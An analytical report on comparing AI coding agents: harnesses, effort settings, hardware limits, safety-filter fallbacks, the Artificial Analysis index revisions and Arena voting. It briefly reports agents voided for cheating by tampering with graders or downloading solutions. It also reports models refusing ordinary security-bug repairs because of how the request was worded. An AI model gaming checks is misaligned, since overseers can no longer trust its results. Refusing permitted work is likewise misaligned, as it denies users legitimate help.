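- On 16 machine-learning contests in *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), all 12 pairings of a GPT model with an outside research harness trailed Codex, by 6.3 to 68.8 points. Each pairing had one run per contest, so the smallest gap is a single medal.

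Li and colleagues, however, found that Codex was not the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on any of their three benchmarks, though Claude Code was best for Claude on two. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, found that makers' own harnesses did better in ten of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and only six of 20 with mini-SWE-agent. Some models evidently do better in their maker's harness on some work, but not dependably enough for a tester to assume an advantage or correct for it with a fixed number of points.

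A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex should compare them as sold. A company choosing a model for its own software should compare models in the same harness, preferably the one it plans to use. The most convincing evidence that one model is better than another in general is a ranking that stays the same across several harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order in all three arrangements that *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested on AI research tasks, but the order of the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed in Li and colleagues' experiment.

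### Effort, and paying for it

Effort settings can change a score as much as a harness can. When Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, its pass rate rose from 25.0% at low effort to 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. In a harder version of the test, without feedback on how close each attempt came, it scored 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. With 60 tasks and one attempt at each, low and medium differ by only two tasks in each version, which is weak evidence that either setting is better. The improvement at high effort appeared in both versions, so it is more likely to be real.

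This makes it hard to say what equal treatment would be. Leaving every model at its default doesn't equalize effort, because the defaults differ. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026, Claude Code ran Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort by default, while Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low. Setting both to "high" may not equalize effort either, because each company decides how much reasoning its label stands for. Li and colleagues caution that the same label may not mean the same amount even across harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page, some harnesses also fix or adjust the effort themselves in ways an outside tester can't see or correct.

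Cost in dollars is a better common measure, because it is what the buyer pays and it means the same thing for every model. It also shows differences between runs with the same effort label. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra at high effort cost $4.66 a task in Pi and solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. At the same effort in DeepSeek's harness, it cost $19.94 a task and solved 52.4%. DeepSeek's harness called the model more than four times as often and sent it six times as much fresh text. Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 a task in Pi, and its pass rate was half that of GPT-6 Astra.

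This does not show that Pi is cheaper in general. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of their three harnesses cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. The harness that sent the least text per step could still use the most tokens, because the model needed more steps. Without a cost beside each score, it is hard to know whether the top entry was better or just had a bigger budget.

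### The computer underneath

A coding agent installs software and runs tests while it works, so its score also depends on the machine the tester provides. In early 2026, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different settings for memory and processing power limits (Segato, 2026, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*). The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits, a difference too large to be due to chance.

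The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources the benchmark recommends and shut the task down the moment it used more. Under that rule, 5.8% of attempts ended in test-system errors. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1% but barely changed the pass rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Most of the gain in pass rate came between triple resources and no limit. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 because the extra memory let the model do things it otherwise could not.

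One task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but runs out of memory on a smaller one. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard tools, which works on both. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better, even though it is the same for every model.

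The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores differed by 1.54 points between runs with normal memory and runs with five times as much. Segato repeated the main findings on several Claude models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. He advises doubting any lead under 3 points unless the testers have published and matched their setups. That seems right, and it applies in addition to the statistical margins, because running more tasks doesn't correct for a difference in setup.

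Benchmarks can reduce the effect of hardware on scores. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Segato's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. GPT-6 Astra's small lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on that version is therefore less likely to be due to hardware than a similar lead on version 2.0, though it could still be due to chance.

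One model, Claude Sonnet 5, still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a higher output limit that might have helped. If Anthropic used a similar setup, part of the 60-point gain it reported from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 may be due to the older model reaching its output limit.

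### When a safeguard steps in

Safeguards create a different problem, because a weaker model may have done some of the work. Claude Fable 5's filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A program that called the model directly got a refusal, unless its developer had turned on the same fallback.

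Suppose that Fable would solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks without its filters, that Opus 4.8 would solve 60%, and that the filters flag one task in ten. If the flagged tasks are as hard as the rest on average, the score is 69% when Opus 4.8 handles them and 63% when each refusal counts as a failure.

Testers scored Fable 5 in different ways. Artificial Analysis published a single score that included the fallback answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one score with the fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly equal, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

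Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, separates the tasks Fable completed alone from those Opus 4.8 finished. On the tasks Fable completed alone, Fable in Claude Code passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.8%. On all tasks, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. The first pair of scores comes closest to measuring Fable itself, but which tasks it covers depended on the filters. A rival's score is comparable only if it covers the same tasks, as GPT-5.5's does here.

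The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its official test because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have left its secret questions on another organisation's servers.

Practice for coding agents has since become more settled. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, in its November 2026 version, scores an attempt normally if a fallback model finishes it. If the AI company's filter blocks the attempt outright, Artificial Analysis tries again up to ten times and gives zero only if every try fails. A refusal by the model itself gets zero immediately. Artificial Analysis also rightly publishes how often each agent was blocked or replaced, so readers can tell that a blocked rate of 2%, for example, lowered an agent's score by at most 2 points.

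The retries are generous, though, because a filter that blocks the same request half the time would nearly always let it through within ten tries. The firm also leaves the abandoned tries out of its refusal rates, although a programmer would notice those interruptions. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because models refused them. Leaving out those refusals makes it a better test of ability but a slightly worse guide to using the product.

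Buyers need the score for the product they will use, with its safeguards on. A team working in Claude Code should therefore count the fallback answers, while a company that calls the model from its own software without a fallback should count refusals as failures. The unrestricted model's score matters to researchers who study what AI can do and to organisations approved to use Mythos, but Fable customers don't get that model.

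The average matters less than the refusal rate on the buyer's own kind of work, and even harmless work can set off a filter. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had refused to fix an ordinary security bug because of how the bug report was worded. Claude Fable 5 had already failed all three attempts at another repair task, written like a report from a hired security tester. In September, Ruby on Rails gave the same report to Fable 5.1, which fixed every problem listed. Three attempts are not many, but a change like that can make an old refusal rate useless. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page warns that its rates describe how the safeguards behaved on the day of the test, and that companies can change those safeguards at any time.

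## Tests run by independent organisations

Buyers who distrust AI companies' own test results can turn to independent organisations that test many companies' models under one published set of rules. These organisations still choose the tasks, the settings and how to rank the models, and those choices can change which model comes first.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its coding index

The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index is a composite index, one number made by averaging scores from several benchmarks. It ranks coding agents at particular effort settings, so Claude Code with Fable 5.2 at high effort is one entry and the same pairing at max effort is another. Version 2.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, has three parts:

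- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 tasks, each a change to a real open-source project.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks in software, machine learning, science, security and system administration.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing code works. The agent writes no patch, and fails if it alters the project's files.

Each agent attempts each task three times. The firm averages the three attempts, then the tasks within each benchmark, then the three benchmarks. Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 49, 64 and 62, which average to 58. Because the benchmarks have equal weight despite their different sizes, one Terminal-Bench task counts as much as two FrontierCode tasks. Solving one more of them on all three attempts adds half a point to the index.

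The firm also publishes each agent's cost, running time and refusals, and the share of its attempts that would have passed but got zero for cheating. Cheating includes tampering with the grader or downloading a published solution. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 checks the full record of every passing attempt for cheating. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then works it out still passes. Costs are based on pay-per-token prices, so they may be quite different from what a subscriber pays.

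AI companies' own models therefore help to mark the tests. Claude models check for cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marks the written answers and applies FrontierCode's marking scheme. These models could favour their makers' products, but Claude agents have the top scores on both benchmarks that Luna marks, so any bias towards OpenAI's models is not large enough to put them first.

### What a FrontierCode score means

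SWE-bench-style benchmarks usually turn one old pull request into one task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, FrontierCode's tasks come from chains of pull requests and from free-form requests. A patch that fails any blocking check scores zero. In Artificial Analysis' version, a patch that passes every blocking check scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the remaining checks.

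A FrontierCode score can therefore be lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would accept. Fable's 49 could mean that 49% of its attempts passed every blocking check with full marks, or that 70% passed with the minimum. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 42 at max effort, so its share could be anywhere from 42% to 60%. The two ranges overlap, so these scores alone don't prove that a larger share of Fable's patches were acceptable. Cognition reported a separate pass rate for version 1.1, which would be more direct evidence.

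Cognition also claims that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, and calls its scores "the most accurate ranking currently available". Cognition is judging its own benchmark, and outsiders can't easily audit the tasks because they are private. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks as well as running them, rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Keeping the tasks private is still a good defence against contamination, so it is hard to say that Cognition should publish them all.

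Artificial Analysis ran Cognition's tests itself and scored Fable 5.2 at 49 and GPT-6 Astra at 43, almost exactly the 49.1 and 42.8 in Anthropic's launch table. Anthropic evidently reported those results fairly. But Artificial Analysis also used Cognition's marking schemes, so any mistakes in the tests or marking schemes would affect both sets of scores.

### The November standings

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives version 2.1 scores for the two best-known coding agents. The table includes the leading entries and some cheaper ones.

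| Agent, model and effort | Index | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, xhigh | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $15.47 | 53 min |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $7.51 | 31 min |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5, max | 58 | 44 | 65 | 66 | $12.61 | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5, max | 56 | 39 | 66 | 64 | $11.40 | 1.4 hours |
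| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 36 | 60 | 64 | $2.89 | 15 min |
| Codex, GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 53 | 42 | 64 | 55 | $5.12 | 25 min |
| Codex, GPT-6.2 Astra, xhigh | 53 | 43 | 62 | 54 | $3.20 | 17 min |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 52 | 42 | 54 | 60 | $1.51 | 22 min |

Claude Code leads Codex by five points. Fable 5.2 at high effort matches or beats Astra at max on all three benchmarks, so no choice of weights could put Astra ahead. Chance is a more serious objection than weighting, because the gap between two agents on this index has a standard error of up to about 4 points by Miller's formula. Repeated attempts and a task-by-task comparison would reduce that error, so the lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

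The tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 depends on the weights, because Fable is better at FrontierCode and Opus is better at Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses different proportions in version 5 of its general index, announced on 27 October. FrontierCode counts for 15% of that index and Terminal-Bench for 10%, and SWE-Atlas is left out. Applying those proportions to the coding scores gives Fable 55, Opus 5.5 52, Astra 51 and Sonnet 5.5 50. Sonnet, which was three points ahead of Astra, is now slightly behind. Someone who mostly wants patches, and seldom asks an agent to explain code, might reasonably prefer this second ranking.

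The cost comparison also depends on which rows are compared. The page compares Fable at xhigh with Astra at max, which makes Codex appear to cost a third as much. But Fable gets the same score at high effort for half the cost. At a score of 53, Fable costs $2.89 a task and Astra costs $3.20, so the large price difference comes mainly from Fable's last five points. GPT-6.1 Sol is better value than either, scoring one point less at about half the cost.

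These scores measure each model together with its harness. Artificial Analysis also ran the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 39 in Claude Code and 28 in Codex. That 11-point difference is more than twice Claude Code's lead at the top. The comparison also leaves out agents from Google, Meta and xAI, so it doesn't show who leads the whole field.

### The revision of June 2026

When it began in May, the index combined Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Atlas and a selection of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In June, with SWE-Bench Pro's grading in doubt, Artificial Analysis replaced those tasks with DeepSWE. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

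If the three parts had equal weight and the other two scores stayed the same, an 11-point rise in the average would require a rise of about 33 points in the part that changed (30 to 36, allowing for rounding). A later table lists GPT-5.5 at 64% on DeepSWE, so it would have scored about 31% on the old Pro selection, which is believable for tasks picked to be hard.

Codex needed only 24 of those 33 points to draw level at 73. If GPT-5.5 had scored ten points lower on DeepSWE, Claude Code would have stayed ahead. Neither GPT-5.5's nor Opus 4.8's programming ability changed in June. Artificial Analysis had good reasons to drop Pro, but a different replacement could have produced a different winner.

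A model's score can depend as much on how a benchmark is marked as on the benchmark itself. In July, Artificial Analysis stopped giving partial credit on SWE-Atlas and began requiring answers to satisfy every item on the marking scheme. GPT-5.5's index score fell from 76 in June to 61 in August, when it scored 36% on SWE-Atlas. If its other two scores stayed about the same, its June score on SWE-Atlas would have been roughly 80%. The questions had not changed, so most of its answers were evidently good but incomplete.

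The weight given to each benchmark can also determine which agent ranks first. An August edition of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex*, using version 1.4, gave Claude Code with Opus 5 a score of 68 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 65. Codex led on DeepSWE, 69% to 60%, but trailed on the other two benchmarks. The agents would have tied at 66 if DeepSWE had counted for half of the index, and Codex would have ranked first if it had counted for more.

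The table follows the contest through five versions of the index.

| Version and date (2026) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, June | Opus 4.8: 73 | GPT-5.5: 76 |
| 1.3, July to August | Opus 5: 67 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 67 |
| 1.4, August | Opus 5: 68 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65 |
| 1.4, early September | Fable 5.1: 70 | GPT-6 Astra: 67 |
| 1.5, 9 September | Fable 5.1: 62 | GPT-6 Astra: 62 |
| 2.1, November | Fable 5.2: 58 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 53 |

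Artificial Analysis' results have changed twice after it revised its tests, though the agents stayed the same. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were level in version 1.3, but three points apart after the firm updated Terminal-Bench and began to void attempts for cheating. In September, Fable 5.1's lead of 70 to 67 over GPT-6 Astra became a tie when version 1.5 brought in the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, among other changes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported the earlier scores, which Arbisoft's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* identifies as version 1.4. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 67 but left the cell for Fable 5.1's score blank.

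Frequent revision is annoying, but keeping an outdated test is worse. Opus 5 had reached 89% on the old Terminal-Bench, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Scores from different versions are not comparable, however. GPT-6 Astra scored 67, 62 and 53 on three versions between September and November, and plotting those scores on one graph would make it look as if the model was getting worse.

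### Other ways to run the comparison

Artificial Analysis compares Claude Code and Codex as developers buy them. Other testers put every model in the same harness.

The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a "bash only" ranking, in which every model gets the same prompt, the same small harness and only a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full new set of results that the AI companies had not reported themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 with 75.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 75.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%. The 1.2-point gap between the two Opus models amounts to six tasks in 500, which is too small to show that the newer one is worse. Willison noted that GPT-5.3-Codex was missing, perhaps because OpenAI did not yet offer it to outside programs.

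Epoch AI applies tighter controls to the same benchmark. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, each model works in a simple loop with a standard set of tools and a fixed token budget. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up the human-written fix. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. When Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its main graph now leaves out the older results. Epoch also labels the benchmark itself "Flawed", and tighter controls can't fix problems in the tasks.

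SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the cloud company Nebius, deals with contamination by continually collecting recent problems from GitHub. A model can't have memorised a repair that programmers made after its training ended. But the tasks keep changing, so a higher score in a later month may only mean that the tasks were easier.

METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. An agent with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This measure is good for following progress over several years and much easier to picture than an index score of 58. It is less helpful for choosing between two close rivals, because the estimates have wide margins of error.

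### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* places models on a common scale even when they have been tested on different benchmarks. An ordinary average would need results for every model on every benchmark. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a high score on a benchmark where most strong models fail raises a model's estimate more than the same score on an easy one. This is similar to comparing students who sat different exam papers by using the students who sat both to work out which paper was harder.

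One score can rest on much more evidence than another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores in Epoch's separate cybersecurity index come from only a few tests. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change to the main index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

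On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index with 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. When Lee wrote about Astra's September results, Astra had 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164. Neither model had changed in between, so Epoch had presumably added results or re-estimated the scale. A gap between two models is therefore more reliable when both scores come from the same day.

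### Where the rankings agree

Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it on software engineering. A different test in November produced a similar result for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, made the test's 206 tasks with help from 14 data companies. The tasks covered 11 fields, from law to chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad" at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, which fits Artificial Analysis' figures well.

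These results agree with the November coding index. The tests use different tasks and methods, so a fault in any one is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Together, the results are decent evidence that OpenAI's best model is weaker at software engineering than its overall rank suggests, and that Anthropic has had a modest lead in coding this autumn.

The testers disagree about which model is best overall. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page puts that model first on the firm's general index, with a score of 65. That score is a poor guide to which effort setting a programmer should use, because coding makes up only a quarter of the index. On the coding index, Fable scored 56 at max effort, two points less than at high effort, and cost almost six times as much.

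### What outside testers can't control

Independent testers depend on AI companies for access. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed in June that Anthropic had let it test Claude Fable 5 before release, so it could publish a score as soon as the model came out. A tester without early access has to start on launch day, when the news is already reporting the company's own results. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that no outsider could evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

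The testers also reuse each other's benchmarks and scores. All three parts of Artificial Analysis' coding index began as other organisations' benchmarks. Epoch takes the scores on its FrontierCode page from Cognition, so they aren't a second measurement. Anthropic's launch table and Artificial Analysis' coding and general indexes all use FrontierCode 2.0. If that benchmark happens to suit Claude, all three will make Claude look better, and a reader could easily mistake them for separate evidence.

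A model can also rank first without being good enough for the job. In October, Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, with about the same background information a new employee would get. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, and the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

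## Blind votes by users

On a voting site, or arena, users rather than benchmark builders choose the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site ranks the models using many thousands of these votes.

The best-known arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Its rankings are influential in the industry, and in 2025 a dispute began over whether its rules favoured the largest AI companies.

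### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. Each AI model gets one rating, and a computer searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. On the usual scale, and leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is:

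P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Ten to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89, so A's chance of winning a user's vote is 1/1.89, or about 53%. A 100-point lead raises that chance to 64%.

Each rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. On Arena's leaderboard for HTML pages on 24 February 2026, the margin was 43 points either way for a model with 222 votes and 9 points for one with 8,265.

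### The boards for code and web pages

Arena's main board for programmers is WebDev, where models build web pages and small web apps. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had 95,449 votes on 34 models on 9 January and, according to Arena, 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June. The table shows the top ten for 16–22 November, taken from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site.

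| Model and effort setting | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 1824 ± 16 | 2,042 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 1819 ± 11 | 4,952 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, xhigh | 1772 ± 9 | 6,785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1769 ± 15 | 2,093 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 1766 ± 15 | 1,913 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 1765 ± 14 | 2,305 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 1764 ± 8 | 9,391 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 1754 ± 15 | 2,067 |
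| Qwen4 Max, xhigh | 1751 ± 16 | 1,797 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 1743 ± 9 | 6,538 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, since a five-point lead means winning less than 51% of votes. Fable's rating had also dropped 14 points since the week before, with no change to the model. Both are clearly ahead of the rest. Fable would beat GPT-6.2 Astra about 58% of the time, a real but modest preference.

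The next seven models are within 21 points of one another, so their order means little. GPT-6.2 Astra is two points above the model it replaced. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is 15 points behind Astra and costs $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with Astra's $40. IT之家 reported that Qwen kept ninth place the following week with a score of 1752.

Claude also led Artificial Analysis' coding index in November. The votes come from different requests and judges than the index, so they are separate evidence for Claude's lead, at least for web pages.

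The order changes on Arena's other boards. Gemini 4 Carbon led the general text board in the same week with 1527, and Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1503. On the agent board, which uses percentages instead of ratings, Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 19.1%, while GPT-6.2 Astra came seventh with 13.9%. The November data did not include Arena's separate code board. In the week ending 6 September, IT之家 listed that board's top three models, all Claudes, at 1552, 1552 and 1551.

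On the WebDev board, voters judge a running page. The early version's standing instructions, which Willison reprinted, steered every model towards a similar style by naming a charting library and telling models to put a grey box wherever an image belonged. The present system, Code Arena, lets models use tools and edit files, and displays the app as they build it. According to *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*, voters judge how well the app works, how usable it is and how closely it follows the request. They see an app even when it contains errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page, so a model can lose votes for a page that doesn't load.

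### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh, Nan and colleagues published the most thorough criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, which builds AI models that compete on Arena's leaderboards. They began asking questions in 2024, after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles (Arena's word for a contest between two answers).

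The researchers' data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of it came from records Arena had published. Those records left out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model which company had made it, and counted it as that company's only if it named the company consistently. Models can misidentify their maker, so the counts are estimates.

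The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 with the models on Arena's leaderboard for images. A company could test many versions this way and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

The large companies also got more data. Every battle sends a user's request to the companies whose models take part. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

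Arena had also retired many models without announcing it. Its official list of retired models had 47 entries, but the researchers found another 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. That gap is fairly small, but retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain.

This is because the Bradley–Terry model has to infer results between models that were never compared directly. The paper illustrates this with chess and tennis. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both games, Tom can probably beat Ronald at chess, but nobody can tell who would win at tennis. Users' requests also change over time, and a retired model's rating comes only from requests made before it was retired. In the paper's simulation of four models whose tasks gradually changed, retiring one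 halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping all four.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much arena data could help a company by training three versions of a small Cohere model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users. The version with no arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the others won 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general exam, scores fell slightly with arena data, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%. The arena data evidently led GPT-4o to rate the model's answers to arena-style requests more highly, without making the model more capable in general.

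Part of the benefit may come from repeated requests. About 7.3% of the requests that Cohere received through the arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

### Why the best of many entries scores too high

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model under different names. All have the same true rating, but each gets a different set of voters, so their measured ratings scatter around the true one. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the highest of the 27 will, on average, be about two standard deviations above the true rating. A company that publishes only that score gains the difference by luck.

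A margin of error of 16 points means a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the expected gain is about 16 points. In November, that would have lifted a model from ninth place on the WebDev board to fifth. OpenAI's rule is to report each model's best score at any effort setting, which inflates results in the same way, though with far fewer attempts.

A company's private versions usually differ in quality, so choosing among them can bring a real improvement as well as a lucky one. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary in their paper, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. More versions should bring a larger gain, so the two figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

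Their experiments on the live site are more informative. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points or more either way, so neither gap proves that one version was better. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have moved up the ranking.

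### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused, because the model they tried seemed worse than several ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, repeats TechCrunch's explanation that Meta may have entered a version that was slightly different from the one available to users and "optimized for conversationality".

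This is a more serious problem than a lucky score. More votes would have made the arena version's score more precise, but developers still couldn't have used that version. Singh and colleagues pointed out that nothing in Arena's system guaranteed that a ranked model matched the public one. Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release and said it had done the same for many other companies.

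### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena denied in a published response that it had given anyone special treatment. It argued that any company could enter as many models as Arena had room for, and that large labs enter more because they build more. Its testing policy had been public since March 2024. Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper estimated 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

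Arena rightly described the difference in scores between the two identical Aya models as ordinary noise. But the case against private testing depends on that noise, because a company can exploit it by choosing which score to publish.

Arena calculated that the best of 50 entries with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. That is plausible but a little low, because the highest of 50 equal entries should be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true rating, and the margins on the November board suggest that this is nearer 15 points. Arena added that the gain fades once the chosen model collects fresh votes. This is true of a gain due to luck, but if a company picks the chattiest version and voters like chattiness, the model will keep its higher rating as fresh votes come in.

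Arena also rejected the paper's claim that Arena data could improve performance by 112%. That figure comes from the ArenaHard experiment, where the score rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result is good evidence that Arena data helps with arena-style requests, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the live boards.

Arena promised several changes and has made most of them. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, provides for a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's public score stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This rule is broader than the original promise, which applied only when more than ten models had been in testing at once, but it no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

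Arena now has a rule for cases like Maverick. A company that wants a public score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena did not adopt the paper's two main recommendations, to publish every private result and to limit the number of private versions. A company can still test several versions, receive the results and users' conversations privately, and release the one that did best. The rules on how often models appear have also changed. A version dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current policy omits that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience", so large companies may still get more data than others.

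### What voters can and cannot judge

Arena's great strength is that its requests come from people who want something done, and many of the requests are new. A company can't train on next month's requests, except for the few that repeat earlier ones. Voters can also judge qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether a page looks good or a game is fun. Those preferences may matter more than a benchmark score to someone who builds landing pages.

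Results vary between sites, however. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 on the HTML board of Design Arena, another voting site. In *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, Udinmwen (2026) attributed its success to consistent design templates. On Arena's WebDev board that month, GLM-5.2 was 61 points behind Fable, so it would have lost about 59% of their battles. The two sites may have had different requests and voters.

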